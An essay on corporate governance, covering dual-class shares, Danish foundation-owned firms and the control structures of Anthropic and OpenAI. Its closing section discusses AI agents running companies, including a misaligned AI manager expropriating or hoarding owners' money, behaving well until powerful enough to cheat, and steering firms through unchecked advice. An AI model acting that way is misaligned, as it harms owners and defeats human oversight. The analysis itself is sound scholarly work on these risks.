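Hettler and Forst found that firms with wider wedges had a lower q but higher accounting profits, whether profits were measured against assets, equity, investment or sales. They suggest that insiders work to raise profits because they expect to enjoy them, and that investors discount the shares because they expect insiders to waste the money later. Since most diversion would lower profits, the American discount, like the West European one, is weak evidence that diversion has already occurred.

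### Controllers choose their stakes

All these comparisons share the weakness that insiders partly decide how much to own. Suppose two founders take their companies public. One expects profits to double and keeps 50% of the shares, while the other expects little growth and sells down to 20%. A few years later the first company will probably have the higher q, although neither founder has diverted any money. Korean families produced a similar pattern by holding profitable firms directly and placing weaker ones lower in their pyramids.

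A simple comparison could also understate the benefit of large stakes if founders keep larger stakes where diversion is easy, as they do in Shleifer and Wolfenzon's model.

Demsetz and Lehn made the general argument in 1985 that if owners choose the ownership structure that suits their company, companies with concentrated and scattered ownership should do about equally well. Across 511 large American companies, they found no relationship between the concentration of ownership and accounting profits. On their argument, stakes could still have an effect, because a firm that needs a large owner to watch over it may tend to have one.

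One remedy is to follow the same firms over time, so that a firm with lasting advantages is compared only with itself. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia did this in 1999 and found that lasting differences between firms explained much of the variation in managers' stakes. After allowing for those differences, they could not conclude that changes in managers' stakes affected performance. But the method works only if stakes change, and in dual-class firms they barely do. Masulis and colleagues report that the median yearly change in their ratio was zero.

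Another remedy is to use an instrument, a variable that predicts ownership but has no other connection with the firm's value. Gompers and colleagues used characteristics that firms had when they first listed. The best predictor of dual-class shares was a company name that included a person's name, probably because founders and families who name a company after themselves want to keep it. Other predictors included the firm's sales rank and its importance in the local economy. Belonging to a media industry was also a strong predictor, but it was directly related to q, so the researchers dropped it as an instrument.

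With the instruments, the estimated effects stayed about the same size, but the effect of votes lost almost all of its statistical significance, while the effect of the cash-flow stake mostly kept it. The most useful test covers firms in which insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the profits, because these insiders all had control and differed mainly in their stakes. In those firms, a larger stake significantly raised value in three of five versions.

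Adams and Ferreira doubt that the instruments work. Companies named after a person often still have the founder or family involved, and much other research connects their involvement with value. The instruments also predicted ownership only weakly in the most useful test, which can leave the estimates almost as biased as uncorrected ones. Even so, they note that the benefit of a larger cash-flow stake is the only result that held under all of the study's methods. In East Asia, by contrast, the evidence about excess control was more robust than the evidence about the stake.

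Masulis and colleagues did not use instrumental variables for the ratio because they doubted that good ones exist. One concern was that managers who plan to take more from the company might first sell shares while keeping their votes. This is unlikely because the ratio changes little from year to year. The results were also similar when the researchers used each firm's ratio from its first year in the sample, and when they adjusted for earlier profitability, a rough measure of the managers' competence. These checks do not address cases where a founder chose a small stake before the company entered the sample, and the researchers accept that some unmeasured difference between firms could still explain the results.

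A study by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, which Adams and Ferreira review, raises a different doubt about large stakes. It covers 142 American companies that switched from one class of shares to two between 1978 and 1998. Insiders had owned 47% of the shares on average. Over the next three years, their stake fell by 5 percentage points while their share of the votes rose by 13 points. By the incentive argument, these changes should have hurt the companies. But where insiders sold at least 2% of the company, profits rose relative to the industry, and the company invested more and sold businesses outside its main line.

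The likely reason is that a founder with most of their wealth in one company avoids risks that other shareholders would like it to take. Selling some shares makes the founder more willing to take those risks. A large stake can therefore reduce the temptation to divert money but also make the controller too cautious. However, these companies chose when to switch, and their q did not change significantly.

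### The founder's vision

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani defend founders' control as a way to pursue a vision, which they define as any strategy the entrepreneur believes will earn more than the market return. They want the law to protect both the controller's freedom to pursue the vision and the minority's share of the proceeds.

Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao in which the threat of removing a founder could harm investors. The founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. With one class of shares, the better project's early results might lead to a fight for control, so the founder picks the quick one. Dual-class shares remove that threat, but they also let an untalented founder neglect the job. In the model, investors gain most when the founder has a good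 reputation and works in an industry where patience is valuable.

Musk made a version of this argument in 2025 about Tesla, which has a single class of shares. He said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" there if shareholder advisory firms' recommendations could lead to his removal. Shareholders who agree with a founder's aims may welcome such control. One SpaceX investor told Bloomberg they were "willing to overpay" to take part. If many investors feel this way, a high share price is a poor measure of how much money they expect to get back.

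If founders' control is valuable, investors should pay more for young dual-class firms than for similar firms with one class. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this on companies that went public between 1980 and 2019. They paired 563 dual-class firms with single-class firms in the same industry that were similar in size and profitability and had listed within two years of them. At the end of the listing year, average q was 3.20 in the dual-class firms and 2.81 in the others, a premium of about 14%.

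The premium then disappeared, and dual-class firms began to trade at a discount between seven and nine years after listing. The discount settled at about 0.2 in q. In the first six years, only dual-class firms run by founders who had been 49 or younger at listing had a significant premium, of about 0.57, and these firms later lost the most value.

Over the same period, insiders sold shares and companies issued new ones. Insiders' average stake fell from about 44% to 34% within eight years, while the wedge widened from 15 to 23 percentage points. In firms whose wedge had widened, q had fallen by about 0.5 relative to single-class firms by the seventh and eighth years. In the other dual-class firms it fell by about 0.2, a drop that could be due to chance.

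The incentive argument predicts this, but the founders' share sales could also be a symptom of decline. A founder who sees growth slowing has a reason to sell before other investors notice, which would widen the wedge and precede a lower q even if the founder ran the company as before. The premium at listing may likewise reflect investor demand, because founders can insist on keeping the votes when investors are eager to buy. Cremers and colleagues found that revenue grew about equally fast in both groups during the first three years, which is evidence against better growth prospects as the explanation but not against excessive enthusiasm among investors.

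The premium also depends on which firms researchers compare. Before matching, dual-class firms had a lower average q than single-class firms in every year after listing. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter studied listings in the 1990s and found that investors paid less for dual-class firms from the start, and that these firms' later returns were not unusually low. This suggests that the founders bore the expected cost when they sold their shares, as Jensen and Meckling's model predicts. Kim, Matos and Xu (2018), in *Multi-Class Shares Around the World*, found no average difference in q between American firms with unequal votes and similar firms without them, but some evidence of a 4% discount in other countries.

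### Companies that change their share structure

Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, offer a reason why having two classes of shares could help a young company and harm an old one. In their model, a founder decides at the start how much effort to put into the company, and can later divert a fraction of its cash flow that grows as the founder becomes more entrenched. If there is only one class of shares, founders put in less effort because they foresee that shareholders can dismiss them once the hard work is done. Founders cannot be dismissed if there are two classes, and the prospect of private benefits gives them another reason to build a larger company.

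Suppose the founder keeps 20% of the shares, values each diverted dollar at 60 cents, and, with two classes of shares, expects to divert 10% of the cash flow on average. Each extra dollar the company earns is then worth 24 cents to the founder (18 cents in dividends and 6 cents in private benefits), compared with 20 cents with one class. In the model, effort and cash flow rise in proportion to this payoff, so both are 20% higher with two classes. Outside shareholders get 20% more than they would with one class while diversion is still close to zero, but 10% less once it reaches 25% of the cash flow (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9).

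To test the model, Kim and colleagues gathered data on American firms from 1971 to 2022, including about 230 that switched to dual-class shares and 350 that gave them up. In the year a firm adopted two classes, its q rose by 0.21 relative to firms that kept one. The gain lasted about five years and had disappeared after ten, but the firm continued to produce more patents. When firms gave up their dual-class shares, q fell at first and then recovered, but their patent output fell permanently.

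These are better tests than comparisons between different firms. Value and patents had moved in parallel in the two groups before the switch. In the early 1980s, the New York Stock Exchange had stricter rules on dual-class shares than its competitors, and the researchers found a gain of similar size when they used this difference. But a founder may adopt dual-class shares because a promising project has just appeared, and that project could raise both q and patents even if the voting rights had no effect.

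The result is hard to reconcile with the view that a controller's extra votes always reduce value. East Asian firms were worth less where controllers had more votes for the same stake, but American firms gained value when they gave founders more secure control. The later decline in value is easier to reconcile with the incentive argument, although the switch to two share classes changed votes and not stakes. Either growing entrenchment or founders selling their shares could explain the decline.

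Researchers have also studied Belgium, which abolished dual-class shares by law in 1934, when they were common there. Companies therefore did not choose when to give them up. According to a 2025 study by Moortgat and colleagues, which Adams and Ferreira review, investors reacted slightly negatively in companies that had used dual-class shares from the start and favorably in companies that had adopted them later. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

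### Controllers with very small stakes

Even if a founder's control is worth having at first, the founder's stake may later become very small. If one class has ten votes per share and the other has one, a controller who owns only ten-vote shares needs just over 1/11 of all shares, or 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. With twenty votes per share, the figure is 4.8%, and if the public's shares have no votes, there is no minimum. A founder can therefore sell most of a large holding without giving up control.

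Bebchuk and Kastiel show that some of the largest American companies already have controllers with small minority stakes, and they expect the number of such companies to grow. By their count, which Cremers and colleagues cite, 21.3% of the dual-class firms in an index of 1,500 large American companies had a controller with less than 15% of the equity. A controller with a 15% stake gains from taking a private benefit of $100 million as long as it costs the company less than about $667 million.

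The same arithmetic explains why such controllers seldom give up their extra votes. Suppose that a company would be worth $1 billion more with a single class of shares, and that control is worth $100 million to the founder. A founder with 40% of the shares would gain $400 million from the change and should agree. A founder with 5% would gain only $50 million and should refuse, which would cost the other shareholders $950 million. Only about 18% of the dual-class firms that Cremers and colleagues studied had moved to a single class within nine years of listing.

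Recent evidence suggests that dual-class firms lose less than expected from chief executives who stay too long. In a 2025 study that Adams and Ferreira review, Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared 79 dual-class firms backed by venture capital with similar single-class firms. Chief executives resigned or boards replaced them at nearly the same rate in both groups, about 7% to 8% a year, and poor performance accounted for a similar proportion of departures. Chief executives of dual-class firms stayed longer overall, with a median of 5.6 years against 4.4, because other companies bought single-class firms twice as often. Adams and Ferreira did not find longer tenure in their own, larger sample of 466 dual-class firms.

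However, a founder who resigns as chief executive can keep the high-vote shares, choose the successor and still approve the company's largest decisions. The turnover figures are therefore more reassuring about failing managers than about controllers who bear little of the financial loss from their choices.

Bebchuk and Kastiel discuss requiring controllers to keep a minimum fraction of the equity, and giving investors extra protection where the controller's stake is small. Another proposal is a sunset clause, which ends the dual-class structure after a set number of years or when the founder transfers their shares. Cremers and colleagues think a time limit should not take effect before the seventh year, since dual-class firms on average keep their premium until then. Kim and colleagues warn that founders who expect to lose control may put less into the company from the beginning. A minimum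 stake would avoid that problem, because founders could keep control as long as they held enough of the shares. But it would also tie more of their wealth to one company, which may make them reluctant to take worthwhile risks.

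## Foundations and trusts that control firms without personal gain

A founder with 5% of a company's shares still loses something when the company loses money. In Denmark, the directors of industrial foundations control many of the largest companies without owning any of the shares themselves. These foundations are nonprofit bodies that each hold a controlling block of shares in a business. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018, a draft of an article published in 2021) reports that they control a quarter of the 100 largest Danish corporations. Companies with foundation owners make up 70% of the value of the Danish stock market. If nothing but a personal stake could stop controllers from taking a company's money, investors in these companies should do badly.

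### The Carlsberg Foundation

The Carlsberg Foundation dates from 1876 and has controlled the Carlsberg brewery since 1882. The foundation has a cash-flow stake because it receives dividends on its shares in the brewery, but its directors have no such stake. If the foundation owned 30% of the shares and Carlsberg paid out $100 million, the foundation would receive $30 million to give to charity or reinvest, and its directors would receive none of it. If a director diverted $1 million from Carlsberg to their own company, the foundation would lose up to $300,000 in dividends, while the director would lose nothing.

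A foundation that controls a firm has no owner. In an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, Thomsen explains that heirs cannot inherit or divide the shares a founder has given away, and that the board has a duty to pursue the foundation's purpose. Some foundations pay the founder's descendants, but most combine long-term development of the company with gifts to good causes.

A founder usually sets up a foundation near the end of their life and chooses its first board. After that, the board normally elects its own new members. At Carlsberg, however, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board. Neither shareholders nor a hostile bidder can remove a foundation's directors. The directors receive a fixed fee, which averaged about $13,600 a year in a sample of 78 foundations. That was a third of what directors of other listed companies earned, and about one foundation director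 in ten received nothing.

These directors combine complete security with no stake, which Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument suggests should be the most dangerous position of all.

### Profits, risk and survival

Hansmann and Thomsen report three comparisons of return on equity, or profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital. Between 1982 and 1992, it averaged 11.4% in large foundation-owned companies, 11.3% in family-owned ones and 10.9% in those with scattered owners. Between 1995 and 2002, the figures were 14.5%, 12.4% and 9.1% respectively. Between 2003 and 2008, 109 foundation-owned companies averaged 11.1%, compared with 12.7% for all listed Danish companies. None of these differences was statistically significant.

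Returns varied less among the foundation-owned companies. In the last of the three periods, the standard deviation was 18.7 percentage points for them and 27.0 for listed companies. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. Longer survival does not show that outside shareholders do better, because a foundation can refuse a takeover bid that they would have accepted.

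Such refusals also distort the comparison of profits. Foreign buyers often purchase highly profitable Danish companies and delist them, which removes them from the comparison group, while foundations usually decline to sell. Foundation-owned companies may also find it harder to raise money, so they may invest only in their best projects, which would raise their average return even if they missed other worthwhile investments. Børsting and colleagues, whom Hansmann and Thomsen cite, found that smaller foundation-owned companies were less profitable than other companies, while larger ones were more profitable. Results from Germany also differ, and one comparison with matched firms found slightly weaker financial performance under foundations.

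The companies that founders gave to foundations were probably already successful, since few people want to be remembered for a failure. But the median company in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample had been controlled by a foundation for more than 50 years, and they doubt that an initial advantage could last that long.

The few listed foundation-owned companies had about the same Tobin's q and share returns as other companies, so investors did not seem to expect unusual losses from diversion. Profits alone could not show how outside shareholders fared. Hansmann and Thomsen also report that very few cases of directors tunneling money to their own businesses have come to light. Some cases may have gone undetected, but large-scale tunneling should have reduced profits or share prices.

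### What might replace a stake

The most direct substitute for a cash-flow stake is a ban on distributing the foundation's profits to the people who run it. The ban does not reward directors for protecting the company's money, but it reduces what they could gain by taking it. Similarly, the officials who ran China's state-controlled companies could keep little of what those companies lost. A director could still arrange a contract with their own business at a bad price, so the ban needs support from rules on such deals.

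Danish foundations must file audited reports that disclose any transaction in which a director has a conflict of interest. A public authority checks that foundations follow the law and their charters, and it can limit excessive fees. It cannot intervene in business decisions, and it can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include poor management. Hansmann and Thomsen know of one recent case of replacement, at a foundation that someone had created to evade creditors.

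Holmström and Milgrom showed that paying people for measurable results can lead them to neglect duties that are harder to measure. A director with share options might favor a risky project that could raise the share price, or hide bad news until the options pay out. Fixed pay also removes these temptations, but directors then earn nothing extra by working hard, so it suits people who already want to do the job well.

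This makes the choice of directors important. Foundation directors were 64 years old on average, compared with 55 in other listed companies, and they stayed longer. Few were likely to be looking for a better job. In one of Hansmann and Thomsen's tests, companies' return on assets was 2.5 percentage points higher when a member of the founding family sat on the foundation's board. That may reflect loyalty to the founder's work, or families may have been more likely to stay involved when the company was doing well.

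All Danish foundations are subject to the ban, fixed pay and supervision, so comparing the foundations cannot show how much any of these contributes. But the foundations differ in how distant they are from their companies' management, and Hansmann and Thomsen used this variation for a more direct test.

### Distance from management

Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 companies between 2003 and 2008. Each foundation held more than half of its company's votes. They gave each foundation one point for each of these features:

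- No more than two of the company's directors sit on the foundation's board.
- Private investors own some of the company's shares.
- Some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter sets out a general charitable purpose.

The second and third features exclude each other, so the highest possible score was 5. Companies with higher scores generally earned more.

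| Score | Average return on assets | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 5% |

After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, each extra point was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher, which is large relative to the average return of 5%. An earlier version, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013), gave almost the same estimate for 113 companies. Because the two versions cover the same years and nearly the same companies, the earlier estimate does not independently confirm the later one.

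Some of the difference probably arises because profits affect structure. A profitable company finds it easier to list its shares and can help its foundation buy other companies. To check this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 companies. These scores predicted returns between 2003 and 2008, while 1998 profits did not predict higher scores later. However, a single year's profits are a rough measure. The relationship almost disappeared when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. Few foundations changed their structure during the period, so that comparison was unlikely to detect an effect.

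The evidence for each feature is weak. When all six entered the regression separately, only private outside ownership was significant, and only at the 10% level. The simple averages for board overlap suggest that a foundation can also be too distant from its company. Companies earned 9.4% on their assets when their directors and executives held up to a quarter of the seats on the foundation's board, 4.0% when they held all of them, and 3.5% when they held none. One or two shared members may keep the foundation informed without letting managers supervise themselves.

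Distance could help partly by leading companies to dismiss weak managers. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds that a company changed its chief executive in a given year by about 1.6, and the effect appeared stronger where profits were low. Hansmann and Thomsen also suggest that directors with a separate role come to see themselves as the founder's successors and take pride in the company's success, though they could not measure this directly.

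The study therefore supports some separation between a foundation and its company's managers. But it measures how well companies are run and does not test whether separation prevents diversion.

### Where foundations failed

Foundation ownership does not by itself ensure good supervision, as Danish savings banks show. A 1988 Danish law let cooperative savings associations become stock corporations controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision. The law had required more than half of each foundation's board to sit on the bank's board, so most of the foundation's directors were supervising a board they belonged to. Parliament removed that requirement in 2011.

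Neither the banks' directors nor the directors of Denmark's successful industrial foundations had a personal stake. Their different results may be because the banks had less separation and no admired founder whose work the directors might feel bound to continue. Banks are also unusually vulnerable in a financial crisis, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of these factors mattered.

In the Netherlands, managers have used foundations to protect themselves from takeovers. Danish foundations mostly began as gifts from owners, so that motive is less likely in Denmark.

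The Milton Hershey School Trust has controlled the Hershey chocolate company for about a century. Most American foundations cannot do this, because a 1969 tax law limits them to 20% of a company's voting shares. Sitkoff and Klick examined Hershey's share price around the trust's abandoned sale of the company in 2002 and concluded that the trust's control was costly. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the wider American market over the four years around the episode. Those returns do not show that abandoning the sale was right, since shareholders might have earned even more from a sale.

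### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public in November 2026 under a structure that separates control from profits further than Carlsberg's does. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no economic rights. The Carlsberg Foundation has a claim on the brewery's profits, although its directors personally do not, whereas neither Anthropic's trust nor its trustees have a claim on Anthropic's profits.

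The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The seven founders control the election of the other three directors through a company that holds another special share, Class F. This share has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters and no claim on profits. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Class F lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date.

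The founders do have a financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and the company's total implies that together they owned roughly a tenth of it before the offering. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them about 2%. With a 2% stake, they would gain from taking a private benefit of $100 million as long as it cost the company less than $5 billion. The trust acts mainly through the directors it chooses. Its four directors are a check on the founders, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy.

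Anthropic's trust has several of the Danish substitutes. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes trustees who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. In October 2026, the four sitting trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the four sat on Anthropic's board, which gives the trust some distance from management, though the Danish averages suggest that having no shared members could leave it poorly informed.

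The trustees may have more direct career incentives than Danish directors do. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected any of the trust's decisions, but trustees who might later work for the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce that concern.

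Others can overrule the trust in at least two ways. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, describes one that applies to a designated director among the trust's four. If the trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a committee of Anthropic's board can withhold approval and put the decision to a vote of employees.

Anthropic's 2023 account also describes "failsafe" provisions, which allow a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the company's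 charter that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. If the founders' special share counts toward the supermajority, outside investors cannot reach it without the founders, who might then matter more to the trust's survival than the public shareholders do.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's controlling nonprofit looks more like a Danish foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the OpenAI Foundation would hold a stake of about 26% in the for-profit company, then worth about $130 billion, and would appoint the company's directors and could replace them. New share issues can reduce that percentage. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, which is closer to how the failed Danish banks were arranged than to the separation that Hansmann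 and Thomsen recommend.

The foundation operates under an agreement with state attorneys general, who oversee charities. According to an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), the attorneys general require the foundation to focus on safety and security, and it can veto company decisions on those issues. The expert thought OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The officials who protect the foundation's mission could therefore also agree to change it.

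Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed a product for safety reasons and lost $10 billion in value. The OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of OpenAI's shares, would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trust would lose nothing because it has no financial stake in the company. The foundation's stake gives it a reason to protect other shareholders' money, but also makes it more expensive for the foundation to favor safety over profit.

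### Mission and expropriation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies legally organized to pursue a public purpose alongside profit. According to Anthropic's S-1, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may therefore give up some profit.

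ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on the sale of Twitter. Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders would have required them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

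Shareholders can lose as much from a decision like that as from tunneling, and either would lower a company's Tobin's q. The two differ in who benefits and in what investors knew when they bought their shares. If Anthropic's board delayed a dangerous model, the trustees would gain no money, and Anthropic had disclosed in its S-1 that such decisions were possible. As in Jensen and Meckling's model, buyers who expect the cost can pay less for the shares, so the earlier owners bear it. But if a trustee arranged for Anthropic to hire the trustee's own consulting firm at twice the market price, the company's stated purpose would not justify it.

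Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a clear example of a disclosed cost. The company put 846.8 million nonvoting shares, about 5% of its stock, into the fund before the offering. Other shareholders give up about 5% of any future dividends, but they could take this into account before buying.

A broad purpose can make it harder to tell whether a decision serves the mission or the people making it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society, and that public benefit is harder to measure than profit. A grant to a charity that a director runs might serve the mission, the director, or both. Conflict-of-interest rules matter because a court or shareholder can more easily check whether a director had a connection to the recipient than whether the grant benefited humanity.

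The Danish evidence may also apply less to a mission-driven company than the similar structure suggests. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the continuation and development of the founder's companies first and charitable giving second. Directors who follow such a charter will usually want a profitable company, as outside shareholders do. Anthropic's trustees must also consider people who own no shares, so even perfectly loyal trustees may sometimes accept lower returns for shareholders.

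## An AI that runs firms it does not own

The people who run foundations and trusts have no stake in the companies they control, but a court can fine or imprison them, and few would get another board seat after a scandal. An AI that ran a company for human owners would have no stake either, and it is much less clear what else would deter it from diverting their money.

### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect millions of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to do business across the economy. *How to Count AIs* proposes that these agents act through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), so that courts can tell which agent caused a harm. Humans own an A-corp and AIs run it. It can hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued.

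It would work like this:

1. A human sets up the A-corp and appears as its owner in a public registry.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key can spend all of the A-corp's money, sign any contract for it and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager can issue tokens that give other AIs narrower powers, such as making purchases of up to $100.
4. Banks and suppliers check each signature against the registry before they deal with the A-corp.
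5. The law treats every act signed with the key or a valid token as the A-corp's own. The A-corp cannot argue that one of its AIs exceeded its authority.

The manager therefore has complete control of the company's money and no claim on its profits. If holding the key counts as holding all the votes, the wedge between voting and cash-flow rights is 100 percentage points, the maximum.

Arbel and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI manager, one whose goals conflict with the company's, could expropriate the company's resources for its own projects. The original keyholder, having trusted this AI by mistake, would have no legal remedy because every signature would be legally valid. But the original keyholder is also an AI, and the human owners face the same danger from it.

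They still expect A-corps to be orderly. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and it would keep both in its A-corp. The manager therefore has a reason to guard the key, test other AIs before trusting them and avoid lawsuits that would cost the company its assets. A-corps that fail at this will run out of money to pay for the computers their managers run on, so the survivors will tend to be well governed.

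This is a good argument that an A-corp will pursue consistent goals, but those goals may not be the owners'. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect the company's goals to match those of its top AI managers. A manager that guards the company's money for its own plans also has a reason to keep that money from the owners, since a dividend leaves the manager with less to spend and brings it nothing in return. In Bebchuk and colleagues' model, controllers with small stakes hoard assets for the same reason. A-corps may therefore be more prone to hoarding than to looting.

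Competition might not protect the owners, because if two A-corps are equally profitable, the one that pays no dividends can grow faster. The owners' main protection is that they can take the assets out and close the company, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A manager that wants to keep operating would have to pay the owners enough to keep them from doing so, but would have no reason to pay more.

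Arbel and colleagues also consider that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. They reply that courts can see an A-corp's wealth and confiscate it, that AIs with a lawful way to gain resources have less reason to break the law, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order they profit from. These replies are more persuasive about harm to the public than about harm to the owners, because if a manager cheats the owners, confiscating the company's assets only makes them poorer.

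### What the law allows

American states do not treat an AI as a legal person, so it cannot own shares in its own name. It also cannot be a director of a Delaware corporation, because the state requires directors to be natural persons. More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

The law is less clear for other kinds of company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, cite Nay's 2023 argument that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company. They want Delaware to permit it openly, as an experiment. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, who would run the experiment, and Nay heads Norm Ai, which is helping to design it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*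 (2026) points out that neither is neutral.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, describes an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, that an AI agent would manage and a single person or business, called the member, would wholly own. The AI would have no right to profits. The member could read all of the company's records, change the AI's training and dissolve the company. The member could also withdraw profits without the AI's agreement, as long as the company kept enough capital. This power would make hoarding harder than in an A-corp whose manager controls every payment.

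The draft gives the member duties of loyalty and care toward the company but states none for the AI. It requires the AI to follow the company's operating agreement and keep a signed record of all its actions. It also makes the AI an agent of the company, so a court might infer a duty of loyalty from agency law. Such a duty would be hard to enforce with damages, because the AI would have no money of its own.

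An AIC could own property, and the draft does not appear to stop it from buying shares in an ordinary corporation if that fits its stated purpose. The AI would then decide how to vote the shares, and the profits would go to the member. An AI could thus control a pyramid of firms without owning any part of it. The draft forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but does not expressly forbid it from owning a corporation that is the member of another AIC. A state committee would have to approve each AIC and could refuse such a chain.

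Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of November 19, 2026. In October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the bill, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

Legislators in several other states want to prohibit companies run by AI. An Ohio bill, which LegiList's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) lists as in a House committee, would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and bar them from serving as officers or directors. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would do much the same, and Fox News reports that a Missouri bill with the same title would also stop AI systems from owning property. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered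 a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a planned bill that would also prevent people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

### Control without votes

None of these bars would stop an AI from controlling a company through the people who hold the votes and the titles. Suppose a founder with 55% of the votes asks an AI to choose the company's suppliers, checks only one contract in fifty, and approves the rest without review. The founder has the formal power to reject any recommendation, but the AI in effect decides forty-nine of every fifty contracts.

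The same could happen in shareholder votes. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using outside firms for voting advice and turned to its own AI system to help with votes at American companies. If many large investors relied on the same model, its advice could settle elections at companies where no single investor has control. Because the AI would own no shares, its influence would not appear in shareholder records and would be even harder to trace than Peter Munk's was at Barrick Gold.

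An AI that only gives advice has less power than one with direct access to a firm's money. The adviser has to persuade someone each time, which gives that person a chance to notice that a deal looks odd. An AI with access can move the money first, and the owners may not get it back by revoking that access. Advice is therefore safer, but only if people examine it carefully. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that legal personhood for AI would be disastrous and recommends that natural persons keep control. A person who signs whatever the AI drafts would formally satisfy such a rule, but the AI would still be making the decisions.

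### The two models when the stake is zero

In the quadratic model of La Porta and colleagues, a controller with no stake diverts 1/k of profits, where k is the strength of shareholder protection. Only the cost of diversion therefore restrains an AI that owns no shares. That cost depends partly on the controller's skill at diverting money, since a skilled controller may not need the expensive lawyers and accomplices that a clumsy one does. If skill makes diversion cheaper, it has the same effect in the model as weaker legal protection.

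| Effective protection (k) | Diverted by a controller with no stake | Diverted by a controller with a 60% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 40% |

Halving k doubles diversion at any stake, but the increase is largest when the stake is zero. If an AI with no stake were skilled enough to reduce k from 10 to 2, it would divert 40 more percentage points of profits, while an equally skilled controller who owned 60% would divert 16 more.

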